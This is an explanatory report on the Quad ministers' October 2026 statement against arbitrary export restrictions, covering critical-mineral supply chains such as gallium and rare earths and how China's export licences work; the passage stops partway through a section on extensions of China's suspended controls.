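# The Quad's critical-minerals cooperation and its criticism of arbitrary export restrictions, October 2026

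## The Quad, critical minerals and export restrictions

The foreign ministers of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) met in Atlanta on 31 October 2026. Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, reported for Reuters that they pledged to work on reliable supply chains and expressed grave concerns about "economic coercion" through export restrictions, but did not name China. Their words leave open which restrictions they meant and how those restrictions relate to the hardware that runs artificial intelligence.

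### What the Quad is

The Quad is an informal grouping with no founding treaty or secretariat. Its statements do not legally bind the four member governments. In May 2026, India's foreign minister described the members as "four maritime democracies" at different ends of the Indo-Pacific (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *EAM's statement to the Press at the end of Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting*, 2026).

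The Quad mostly holds meetings and publishes documents. The May meeting in Delhi lasted about an hour, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad)* (2026), and the ministers issued four documents with it: a joint statement, a factsheet, a statement on energy security and a framework for critical minerals. An hour is too short to negotiate four documents, so officials do that work beforehand. Any action afterwards depends on whichever national ministry has the money or legal power to take it.

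The Atlanta meeting was the Quad ministers' third of the year, according to IANS's *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026). As of May, the heads of government had not held a summit since September 2024. In *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, Dhruva Jaishankar, who runs the think tank ORF America, attributes this largely to disputes between India and the United States over tariffs and over Donald Trump's dealings with Pakistan's military leadership. He also argues that the four countries have meanwhile worked harder on fewer subjects, including critical minerals.

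The Quad launched a dedicated minerals programme, the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative, in July 2025. Its ministers warned at the time that relying on any one country for processing and refining could expose industries to coercion, price manipulation and disruption, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) policy summary *Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026).

### What makes a mineral critical

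A critical mineral is one that a government judges economically or militarily important and at risk of supply disruption. Each government draws up its own list. The American list has the most explicit legal basis, the Energy Act of 2020, which sets three tests. The mineral must be essential to the country's economic or national security. It must serve an essential function in making a product whose absence would have significant consequences. Its supply chain must be vulnerable, whether to foreign politics, war, protectionism or a sudden jump in demand. *Global Maps of Critical Mineral Production in 2023* (2025), published by the US Geological Survey (USGS), which keeps the list, restates these tests.

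Congress excluded fuel minerals from the definition of critical minerals, along with water and common sand, gravel and stone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey's Critical Minerals List*. Yet the 60-mineral list of November 2025 includes uranium and the coal used in steelmaking. Neither was on the draft list. The government added them after two executive orders directed officials to consider them, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The label therefore involves a fair amount of political judgement.

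None of the tests measures how scarce a mineral is in the ground. Rare earths, seventeen chemically similar metals whose biggest use worldwide is in magnets, are relatively abundant in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to mine are less common (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths*). Gallium is a more extreme case.

### From bauxite to chip

Gallium is rarely mined for its own sake. Most of it comes from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains an average of 50 parts per million, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*. Guinea mines 34% of the world's bauxite, more than any other country. To make alumina, the oxide from which smelters make aluminium, plants dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda. Some of the gallium also dissolves and builds up in the liquid, and plants with the right extra equipment can extract it. A smaller amount comes from zinc-processing residues. Both sources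 yield low-purity gallium, of which China produces 99%.

Chipmakers cannot use low-purity gallium, because traces of other elements change how a semiconductor conducts. A second set of plants purifies it. Only one company does this in the United States, in New York, using imported metal and factory scrap. Other firms combine the pure gallium with arsenic, grow the compound into crystals and slice them into wafers, on which device makers build laser diodes and integrated circuits. Gallium nitride, the other main compound, is also used in integrated circuits. In 2025 the United States imported only about $15 million worth of gallium metal and $120 million worth of gallium arsenide wafers.

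Refining, the stage between mining and wafer production, turns an ore, a concentrate or a by-product into a metal or compound pure enough for industry. For rare earths, it includes separating the metals from one another, which is hard because their chemical properties are similar.

Mines outside the United States produced about 440 million tonnes of bauxite in 2025. At 50 grams of gallium a tonne, that ore held roughly 22,000 tonnes of gallium, while world production of the metal was about 900 tonnes. Even if all of that production had come from bauxite, plants would have captured only about 4% of the gallium in the ore, and the rest would have gone out with the waste or stayed in the alumina as an impurity. Gallium is plentiful, but countries outside China lack working equipment to extract it. This makes low-purity gallium production a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that losing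 one stops the stages after it.

A high price does not fix this quickly. The IEA points out that supply of a by-product responds weakly to its own price. The owner of an alumina plant, for example, decides how much ore to process based on the aluminium market. A lasting rise in the gallium price could persuade the owner to install recovery equipment, but the plant would then have to compete with China, which has the capacity to make 1,600 tonnes a year and uses a little over half of it. China's idle capacity of about 700 tonnes equals more than three-quarters of current world output, and any newcomer has to worry that China will use it and push the price down. Other countries have about 120 tonnes of capacity between them and made 9 tonnes in 2025. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016.

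### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Mines have to be where the ore is, but refineries can be built almost anywhere, and in practice they cluster where the factories are. In *Global Maps*, the USGS attributes this to the workforce, infrastructure and nearby customers that a manufacturing economy provides. Japan and South Korea are leading refining countries, although neither is a leading miner. Australia, Brazil, Chile and Peru export ore. In 2023, China bought 64% by value of the metal ores and concentrates traded worldwide.

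The same USGS figures show that China's share of world output is generally much higher in refining than in mining. For cobalt, it had 1% of mining and 80% of refining in 2023. The shares were 21% and 59% for aluminium, 8% and 44% for copper, and 34% and 69% for titanium. Niobium is an exception, with Brazil holding a little over 90% at both stages. Refining remains concentrated across the main energy minerals, where the leading country's average share rose from 68% in 2020 to 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

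Cost is a large part of why the pattern persists. In another chapter of that outlook, the IEA estimates that a refinery outside the leading countries costs an extra 20% to more than 150% to build and about 50% more to run. Equipment is another obstacle, as ultra-high-purity gallium refining relies on only one or two specialised suppliers. Even with the machines, a new refiner has to spend a long time tuning the process before its product passes a chipmaker's tests, work that incumbents completed years ago.

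### Who produces what

China is the largest producer of gallium, germanium, rare earths and tungsten, but the available figures do not all cover the same stage of production.

Germanium has the least clear figures. It is a by-product of zinc ores and some lignite coal, and most producers do not publish their output. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, gives no world total and warns that the available estimates are difficult to verify, so any precise Chinese share deserves some suspicion. Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, provides good mining figures, but USGS left tungsten out of its 2023 map of processing because refiners turn the ore into several products that are hard to track.

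China, the top supplier, had 85% of rare earth refining in 2025, down from over 90% in 2023, according to the press release for the IEA's outlook, *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026). However, the IEA's chapter on high-tech minerals still puts China's share above 90%. The 85% figure is probably better, because it comes with a date and an explanation for the fall, which the IEA attributes to new American projects and higher output in Malaysia.

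| Mineral and stage | World output, 2025 | China's share | Other producers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, low-purity metal | about 900 tonnes | 99% | Russia 6 tonnes, Japan 3 tonnes | Schnebele |
| Germanium, refining | no reliable total | largest producer, share unknown | Belgium, Canada, Germany, Russia, United States | Tolcin |
| Rare earths, mining | 390,000 tonnes | 69% | United States 51,000 tonnes, Australia 29,000 tonnes | Johnston |
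| Rare earths, refining | no total given | 85% | Malaysia, United States | IEA |
| Tungsten, mining | 85,000 tonnes | 79% | Vietnam 3,000 tonnes, Kazakhstan 2,400 tonnes | Saloum |

Three Quad countries, the United States, Australia and India, together mined about 21% of the world's rare earths in 2025. But the United States, which mined 51,000 tonnes, made only 8,900 tonnes of refined compounds and metals, double the 2024 figure. The Quad countries mine very little tungsten. Australia mined 1,000 tonnes, and the United States has had no commercial tungsten mine since 2015.

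### Bans, quotas, taxes and licences

An export restriction is a government measure that limits what may leave the country. China is one of many countries that use them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, keeps an inventory of these measures, and OECD (2026) finds that they cover up to 70% of world exports of cobalt and manganese, 47% of graphite and 45% of rare earths. There are four kinds of restriction, and each can create a difference between the price buyers pay inside the exporting country and the price buyers pay elsewhere.

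A ban cuts legal exports to zero. Prices abroad rise because that supply is lost, and prices at home tend to fall because producers can sell only to local buyers. Governments often impose bans to make ore cheaper at home. Indonesia bans exports of nickel ore, Zimbabwe of lithium ore and Malaysia of raw rare earths. Gabon plans to ban manganese ore exports from 2029 so that more of the processing happens there.

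A government can also ban exports to a single country, but the effect is less predictable because traders elsewhere may still have metal to sell there. China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the gallium ban for a year in November 2025. In 2025, American imports of germanium metal fell by an estimated 67%, while imports of gallium metal more than doubled, to about 25 tonnes, at a unit price about 30% higher. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, so much of what the United States imported was presumably older stock or Chinese metal that had passed through other countries.

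An export quota limits how much can be sold abroad, and the price then depends on demand. Once exporters have used up the quota, extra foreign demand raises only the price, and the firms that hold quota keep the extra revenue. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines 74% of the world's cobalt, banned cobalt exports in February 2025, citing low prices, and replaced the ban with a quota in October. For 2026 and 2027 the quota is 96,600 tonnes a year, about two-fifths of what the country mined in 2025. Cobalt prices rose by around 130%, which the IEA attributes largely to these restrictions.

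An export tax works the other way round: the government sets the charge and leaves the quantity open. Anyone who pays may ship. If the tax is a fraction *t* of the home price, then, leaving freight aside, trade settles where

foreign price = home price × (1 + *t*).

With a 25% export tax, metal that costs $100 at home costs $125 abroad. The home price usually drops somewhat, so foreign buyers do not pay the whole tax. Their share depends on whether they can buy elsewhere, and for a mineral with one dominant producer they mostly cannot. Exports shrink, but they stop only if the tax is so high that nobody will pay it. The revenue goes to the exporting country's treasury.

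An export licence is a permit that an exporter must obtain before shipping a controlled good. China requires one for all four minerals in the table. Licensing has no fixed effect on quantity or price. It causes only some delay and paperwork if officials approve every application promptly, but amounts to a ban if they approve none. According to the OECD's 2026 inventory, licences and taxes are the most common restrictions. Licensing requirements made up 38% of the new measures introduced in 2024, compared with close to a quarter for outright bans.

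Because the rule itself reveals so little, the practical way to judge a licence system is by the resulting shipments and prices. The IEA reports that gallium now costs around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Under the tax formula, a 400% export tax would produce a fivefold gap. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium in the first nine months of 2023, the year it introduced licences, then 18,787 kilograms in the same months of 2024 and 7,520 kilograms in 2025. The ban on sales to the United States makes the 2025 figure harder to interpret. The ban was not yet in force when exports roughly halved between 2023 and 2024, but buyers may have stocked up in 2023 before the licences took effect, which would make that drop look steeper than it was.

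## What was said and pledged in Atlanta on 31 October 2026

The Atlanta meeting lasted about 40 minutes, according to the Japanese news report *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The Delhi meeting had lasted an hour. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, hosted S. Jaishankar of India (not the analyst Dhruva Jaishankar), Toshimitsu Motegi of Japan and Penny Wong of Australia. All four were in the city for a two-day meeting of foreign ministers from the G20, a group of major economies that includes China. They met shortly before Rubio hosted the closing session.

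The timing suited the United States, which, Shalal reported, has been trying to unite G20 countries that worry about China's dominance in rare earths and other critical minerals. Motegi pursued a similar aim at the larger G20 meeting. He spoke at all three sessions, on geopolitics, energy and supply chains, and called for action on export restrictions and excess production capacity, according to 日本時事新聞's *G20外相会合、茂木外相が3会合で発言 海峡の航行回復と過剰生産を提起* (2026). The Quad ministers criticised both in their own text.

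The State Department issued that text the same day as a single document titled "Quad Joint Press Release on Economic Prosperity and Security", according to Targeted News Service, which redistributes American government releases. It covers minerals along with AI, mobile networks, ports, fuel and shipping, whereas minerals had a separate document in Delhi.

### Money, plans and concerns

*Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) covers the release for the Indian news agency IANS. The table sorts the release's main items by what the four governments committed to.

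| Subject | What the ministers announced | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI | More than $85 million in technical and financial assistance across the Indo-Pacific | Money, as a joint intention |
| Minerals from waste | $10 million for recovery facilities in India and Southeast Asia | Money, from the United States alone |
| Chips and AI hardware | An effort to find supply-chain chokepoints before they cause disruption | Plan |
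| Export finance | A meeting of the four countries' export credit agencies in Tokyo on 18 November | Plan, with a date |
| Business | A first Quad Business Leaders' Forum | Plan |
| Mobile networks | A choice of priority countries for 5G and 6G cooperation, and a list of trusted 5G projects to develop | Plan |
| Ports | Modernisation work with Fiji at three ports, and an Australian study of a possible new one | Plan, partly under way |
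| Export restrictions | "Grave concerns" about economic coercion | Concern |
| Overcapacity | Criticism of non-market policies that disrupt supply chains | Concern |
| Shipping | The "absolute necessity" of protecting navigation in the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea and the Bab el-Mandeb Strait | Concern |

The ministers gave a figure for only one minerals item, $10 million from the United States for recycling, which the other three countries merely "welcomed". That is less than the roughly $15 million the United States spent in 2025 on imported gallium metal, which is a tiny market.

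The Tokyo meeting could matter more for minerals than its place in the list suggests. Export credit agencies are government-backed lenders and insurers that help companies trade and invest abroad, and mines and refineries need the kind of long-term finance they provide. However, the ministers asked the agencies only to identify opportunities for practical cooperation, and did not give them a sum to lend or projects to consider.

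Much of the release is similarly tentative. The Quad members will "identify" countries for network cooperation and "explore" simpler customs procedures for recyclable material. Some other parts describe work they have already done, such as a fuel security forum in September and more than 2,000 infrastructure fellowships. Rubio also told reporters about a project unrelated to minerals, a $20 million effort to improve digital infrastructure in Palau.

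The $85 million for AI is the largest sum, but the commitment is less firm than the headlines made it look. Shalal wrote that the group "pledged" it, but according to Jha the ministers expressed an intention to provide it. They did not specify how much each country would contribute or how they would distribute the assistance. Some of it is to go through a new Quad SI Accelerator. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people, but the ministers explained in a footnote that it refers to artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. The term is presumably American, since the footnote names only the other three countries.

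### The complaint in four versions

The Quad expressed its concerns about supply in four texts between July 2025 and November 2026. The wording changed each time, which affected the goods and conduct the four countries were criticizing.

The Quad's *Joint Statement from the Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Washington* (2025) called for a region in which all countries are "free from coercion" and opposed attempts to change the status quo by force or coercion. This language is mainly about territory and the sea. On minerals, the ministers warned that depending on any one country for refining creates risks that include coercion and price manipulation. They launched the minerals initiative in a separate fact sheet, *2025 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2025).

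In the *Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), issued in New Delhi on 26 May, the Quad's ministers wrote of "strains on global supply chains" and again named critical minerals and price manipulation in their passage on export restrictions. Their remedy, announced in the Quad's *Factsheet* (2026), was a framework for coordinating investment in mining, processing and recycling.

In Atlanta, the ministers expressed "grave concerns regarding economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions". They extended those concerns to non-market policies and practices, the Quad's term for state support and direction that lead firms to produce or set prices differently than they would under competition. They said these policies and practices cause overcapacity and disrupt supply chains in "critical industries".

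The Atlanta sentence added overcapacity and dropped critical minerals and price manipulation, although the release mentioned minerals elsewhere. It is broader and vaguer than the Delhi version. Read literally, it covers arbitrary restrictions on fuel or fertiliser as well as gallium, and "critical industries" could include steel or solar panels.

For minerals, export restrictions and overcapacity can reinforce each other, even though the first objection is to a country selling too little abroad and the second is to a country producing too much. Surplus capacity keeps prices low, which drives out producers elsewhere or deters new ones. Once few alternatives remain, an export restriction does far more damage. Gallium fits this pattern because China has idle capacity and other suppliers are lacking. The ministers stopped naming the goods, but by adding overcapacity they moved closer to explaining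 why export restrictions work.

The heads of government shortened the Atlanta sentence when they met in Manila on 17 November. In the *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), they expressed "grave concerns about economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions", which is the first half of the Atlanta sentence with one word changed. They dropped the second half, on non-market policies and overcapacity, and did not restore the references to critical minerals or price manipulation.

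The leaders may have left out overcapacity simply to save space, since the Manila release is short and they had one paragraph for the whole state of the region. They may also have been cautious towards Beijing, because China's one-year suspension of its gallium ban was due to expire that month and Washington had something to lose. The texts do not show which explanation is right. But the leaders kept the criticism of export restrictions, so the four governments evidently still agreed on it at the highest level.

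### "From one country"

Reuters asked Rubio whether the ministers' criticism was aimed at China, according to Deng and Chu (2026). In their article, *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts attacked the statement.

Rubio answered that the Quad was not "an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition". He added that the statement raised concerns about behaviour and activities "coming repetitively from one country", Shalal reported. The remarks are compatible if the first is about the Quad's purpose and the second is about this particular complaint.

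In the second remark, Rubio ruled out a general complaint about every government that restricts exports. The ministers' words might otherwise fit the Democratic Republic of the Congo's cobalt quota or Indonesia's ban on nickel ore. He was also answering a question about China, so there is little doubt that he meant China. Jacob (2026), in *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence*, likewise took the statement to reflect concerns about Beijing.

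Rubio gave this explanation to reporters, but the text that India, Japan and Australia agreed to names nobody, so each of them can be as explicit as it chooses at home.

Japan had been "extremely critical" of Beijing over its restrictions on mineral exports, in Shalal's words, but its foreign ministry's account of the Atlanta meeting did not name China either. IANS's *Quad discusses sea tensions, economic coercion* (2026) summarised the account, which attributed the concern about export restrictions and overcapacity to all four ministers. They also discussed the East and South China Seas, but the account attributed to Motegi alone the strong opposition to unilateral attempts to change the status quo by force or coercion. According to IANS, Motegi also described the meeting as a chance to "demonstrate the outcomes of practical cooperation", particularly in economics.

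S. Jaishankar, India's minister, was less pointed. He wrote on X that he had spoken about countering non-market practices and about growing economic stresses in the Indo-Pacific. He also stressed deeper cooperation on supply chains, technology, critical minerals and energy security, according to the Hindustan Times report *Quad calls out export curbs, Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026). India has reason to worry about interrupted trade because, according to the same report, it relies on China for critical minerals and imports much of its fertiliser and energy through the Gulf. The passage on shipping may therefore have been at least as urgent for India as the one on export restrictions.

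### The leaders in Manila

In Atlanta, Rubio said only that a leaders' meeting would "hopefully" be announced very soon. Seventeen days later, Donald Trump met Prime Ministers Anthony Albanese of Australia, Narendra Modi of India and Takaichi Sanae of Japan in Manila during a conference of Southeast Asian governments. It was Trump's first formal summit with the other Quad leaders.

Trump said that the leaders had reached agreements on minerals. The Quad leaders' joint release does not support him. It has six items:

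- a Business Leaders' Forum, now scheduled for early 2027
- the SI Accelerator, which the leaders affirmed without attaching a sum
- a maritime surveillance initiative, with a joint exercise for patrol aircraft in 2027
- undersea cables, including a new Australian contribution on electricity cables
- closer cooperation on cybersecurity
- a condemnation of terrorism and a commitment to work together against it

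The leaders' closest reference to minerals in the release was a general claim that "we are securing critical supply chains". They did not use the word "minerals" or mention the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative, the May framework or the American recycling funding from October. They also did not publish a minerals agreement with the release.

Trump may have been referring to the May framework, although the foreign ministers had announced it almost six months earlier. He may instead have meant a declaration on AI supply chains by India, the United States and eight other countries, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported the day before the summit. That declaration came from Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, not the Quad. He could also have meant bilateral deals,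 which would not need to appear in a joint release.

Trump's remark is not good evidence of a new Quad commitment on minerals. An agreement that changed the supply of minerals would have to identify the parties and what each had promised to finance, buy or build, and the leaders' release includes none of these details.

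## How China's export licences for minerals work

The "one country" in Rubio's answer restricts mineral exports mainly through licences, whose effect depends on how officials handle each application.

China's Ministry of Commerce runs the licensing system under the Export Control Law of 2020 and a set of regulations in force since December 2024. Both cover dual-use items, which are goods or technologies with civilian and military uses.

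### One shipment of gallium

Suppose a Chinese producer has an order for 100 kilograms of gallium from an American company that makes wafers.

The producer first checks whether the metal is on the ministry's control list. This is easy for gallium, which has required a licence since August 2023, but harder for other goods because the list describes them by their technical properties. The ministry's licence catalogue helps exporters and customs officers match goods to the rules, and its current edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to 智通財經 (2025). However, a customs code alone does not determine whether a good is controlled. According to Asiatopro's Japanese guide *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), the April 2025 notice on seven rare earths covers 97 codes, but these are only a reference and the real scope may be wider. Even an unlisted good needs a licence if the exporter knows, or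 should know, that it could endanger China's national security or end up in weapons of mass destruction.

The producer then checks whether the customer is on the ministry's separate list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export Chinese dual-use items. An exporter with a genuine special need to supply a listed organisation must ask the ministry for approval, as Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) explains. China also bans exports of any dual-use material to American military users or for military use.

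If the customer passes, the producer applies through the provincial commerce department. The application includes the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents identifying the end user and end use. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without permission.

That promise is awkward for an intermediate material like gallium. The wafer maker's customers make laser diodes, some of which may go into data centres and some into weapons. Officials decide how far down this chain to require paperwork. Each further step involves a company that has no contract with the Chinese producer and may not want to disclose its customers to a foreign government.

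Reviewers then weigh national security and interests, China's international obligations, the sensitivity of the goods, the destination, the end user, the end use and the exporter's record. The law sets no threshold for any of these, and "national interests" could cover almost anything. The ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide after it accepts an application, but a request for more documents can delay acceptance. Exports with a major effect on national security go up to the State Council, China's cabinet.

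An approved exporter receives either a single licence, valid for up to a year and tied to one end user, or a general licence, which allows repeated shipments for up to three years. The difference matters a lot to a factory that needs gallium every month. After a refusal, the customer at least knows to look elsewhere. If the ministry does not answer, the exporter cannot treat the silence as approval, and customs will not clear the metal without a licence.

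Exporters apply for licences, and the ministry reviews the applications and approves those that meet the requirements, according to the official description a spokesperson gave in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

### How delay restricts trade

A slow review and a stingy one look alike to a customer waiting for metal, but they have different effects. Monthly exports come down to

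exports = licences issued per month × average size of a licensed shipment.

Suppose the wafer maker uses 100 kilograms a month and needs a licence for each delivery. If reviews start taking two months longer, it misses 200 kilograms once, and deliveries then resume at the old rate. A two-month stock would cover the gap. If officials instead approve only half of the applications, they in effect impose an unpublished quota. The company then receives 50 kilograms less than it needs every month, and any stock eventually runs out.

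Officials can also treat applicants differently by industry. By May 2026, carmakers and consumer electronics firms were receiving rare earth licences, while companies in fields with potential military applications still faced delays, according to *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV. This pattern is consistent with a genuine security policy, but also with an effort to put pressure on American aerospace and chip companies without upsetting everyone else.

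The controls restrict some exports before any official sees an application. Unnamed sources cited by 李 (2026) in *中國稀土供應商暫停對美出貨* said that several Chinese rare earth suppliers had been refusing to ship to the United States since August 2026 because they feared Beijing's reaction. If a supplier declines an order for this reason, the ministry has no application to refuse, so even a complete record of its decisions would understate the effect of the controls.

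### The controls from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main notices in order, with the ministry's announcement numbers. A control applies to exports to every country unless it names a target.

| Date issued | Notice | Materials or targets | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | No. 23 of 2023 | Gallium and germanium | In force |
| 20 October 2023 | No. 39 of 2023 | Graphite | In force |
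| 15 August 2024 | No. 33 of 2024 | Antimony and superhard materials | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | No. 46 of 2024 | United States: military ban, and near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Military ban in force, near-ban suspended |
| 4 February 2025 | No. 10 of 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force |
| 4 April 2025 | No. 18 of 2025 | Samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium | In force |
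| 9 October 2025 | Nos. 55 to 58, 61 and 62 of 2025 | Five more rare earths, equipment, batteries, technology and some foreign-made goods | Suspended |
| 6 January 2026 | No. 1 of 2026 | Dual-use exports to Japan | In force |
| 22 June 2026 | No. 23 of 2026 | Ten American companies | In force |

The first three notices created licensing requirements and let officials decide how strictly to apply them. The December 2024 notice went further and directed their decisions. Clause 1 of its text, reprinted in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. Under clause 2, officials would "in principle" not license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, to the United States, and would examine the end user and end use of graphite exports more strictly.

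The notice also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who breaks these rules by passing Chinese-origin goods to American buyers. The rise in American imports suggests that Chinese gallium reached the United States through other countries before the suspension in November 2025. If it did, the traders who resold it were breaking these rules.

Several of the notices closely followed American measures. The December 2024 notice came a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The February 2025 notice came on the day a new American tariff took effect, and the April notice came two days after Donald Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs. Reuters describes the April controls as retaliation for those tariffs.

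The April notice is probably the most important of them in practice. Asiatopro reports that Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, concluded this from the number of inquiries it received from companies in 2025. Samarium, dysprosium and terbium go into permanent magnets used in cars, industrial machinery and electronics. China has never suspended this notice, although much coverage of the later truce might suggest otherwise.

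### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025, China issued six notices at once. Four of them added goods to the licensing system, as the finance portal reprint 中金在线's *涉超硬材料、稀土、锂电池等出口管制 商务部、海关总署连发4则公告* (2025) sets out:

- No. 55 covered superhard materials, including synthetic diamond powder and grinding wheels.
- No. 56 covered equipment and supplies for producing rare earths, such as centrifugal extractors and sintering furnaces.
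- No. 57 covered holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, which would have brought the number of licensed rare earths to twelve out of seventeen.
- No. 58 covered lithium batteries and artificial graphite for their anodes.

No. 62 controlled rare earth technology, including technology for mining, separation and magnet production. Together, No. 62 and No. 56 would have made it harder to build a refinery outside China. A country that objects to Chinese export licences can refine its own rare earths, but it may need Chinese machines and engineers to do so.

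No. 61 had the widest scope because it applied to goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export listed goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese rare earth technology. A German company selling a $10 magnet to a South Korean buyer would have needed a licence if the magnet contained just one cent's worth of Chinese dysprosium.

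China cannot stop a lorry in Germany, but it can refuse the magnet maker's next order of dysprosium, so a company with no other supplier would probably comply. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long used this kind of control on semiconductors. The usual American threshold for domestic content is much higher than China's, at 25% of a good's value or 10% for some destinations, but other American rules cover foreign goods made with American technology regardless of their American content.

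The same notice told officials how to treat particular uses. They would in principle refuse applications for foreign military users. They would decide case by case on applications for:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below
- developing or making memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the production equipment, test equipment and materials for such chips
- developing artificial intelligence with potential military uses

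All leading AI processors are logic chips made with processes finer than 14 nanometres, so the chip categories alone would have covered the core of an AI server. The AI category is less clear, because almost any model that writes software or analyses images has potential military uses, and the notice did not set a test for deciding which models count.

Ordinary licences already involve individual review, so the clause on case-by-case review did not amount to a ban and added only a signal to officials that these applications needed special care. Because the system relies so heavily on officials' judgement, this would probably have meant longer waits, but the effect was never seen.

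### What China suspended in November 2025

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. On 7 November, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended all six notices until 10 November 2026. The four notices on goods were due to start on 8 November and the 0.1% rule on 1 December, so none of them took effect. Only the controls on technology and on the resale of Chinese-made rare earth items between foreign countries had applied, for about a month.

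China separately suspended clause 2 of the December 2024 notice until 27 November 2026. This lifted the near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, but exporters still needed a licence. Our producer's application for 100 kilograms of gallium, which would almost certainly have been refused under clause 2, went back to ordinary review. Clause 1 still barred exports to military customers.

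The American account of the deal described much broader concessions by China. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China had promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Fortune (2025) reported that the White House also said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to benefit American users and their suppliers worldwide.

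General licences could have reconciled the two accounts. If officials had issued them freely, the April 2025 controls would have formally remained in place, but companies would no longer have had to wait for approval. However, the promise to issue these licences left the decisions to the same officials as before, and six months later American companies were still short of scandium and of yttrium, which is used in protective coatings for aircraft engines.

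### The May summit and the supposed June deal

The two presidents met again in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on rare earth processing equipment and technology. It did not repeat the earlier promise to eliminate the controls. Benchmark Minerals' *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets this as the US implicitly accepting that the licensing system will stay, and Reuters reached much the same conclusion.

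Beijing's statements after the summit did not mention a rare earth deal, according to S&P Global (2026). The pledge is therefore hard to enforce, because the only published version comes from the side that wants it kept.

Neodymium is an odd item on the American list because it is not among the seven rare earths that need a licence or the five in the suspended package. The complaint may be about neodymium magnets, many of which need a licence because they also contain dysprosium or terbium. It may also reflect suppliers' caution about selling any rare earth to Americans.

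Some coverage of the Manila summit also seems to describe a deal in June 2026. An Al Jazeera article, republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *Trump announces critical minerals agreements at Quad meeting in Manila* (2026), mentions restrictions that China imposed "last year" and an agreement "in June" to restore American access to rare earths. This almost certainly means June 2025, when negotiators in London agreed on a framework to restart Chinese licensing. If any agreement changed things in 2026, it was the one in May.

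China tightened its controls in June 2026. On 8 June, the Pentagon expanded its list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Two weeks later, China banned dual-use exports to ten American companies, with immediate effect, and barred anyone in other countries from passing them Chinese dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Most of the ten are defence contractors or drone makers, but two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American rare earth industry.

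A ban on buying rare earths from China may have little direct effect on MP Materials, which has its own mine in California. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the measure largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports but argues that it hinders American efforts to build an independent supply chain by raising costs and delaying rare earth projects. This is plausible because a new refinery needs equipment and chemicals as well as ore, and China can treat some of those as dual-use items too. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) quotes Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying that the restrictions showed how fragile the truce was.

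### The extensions after Atlanta

When the Quad ministers met in Atlanta, the suspension of the October 2025 package had ten days left. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had told the Senate in July that China was not sending enough critical minerals (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). Xi's visit to Washington in September brought no progress on the restrictions (Fulco, *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*).

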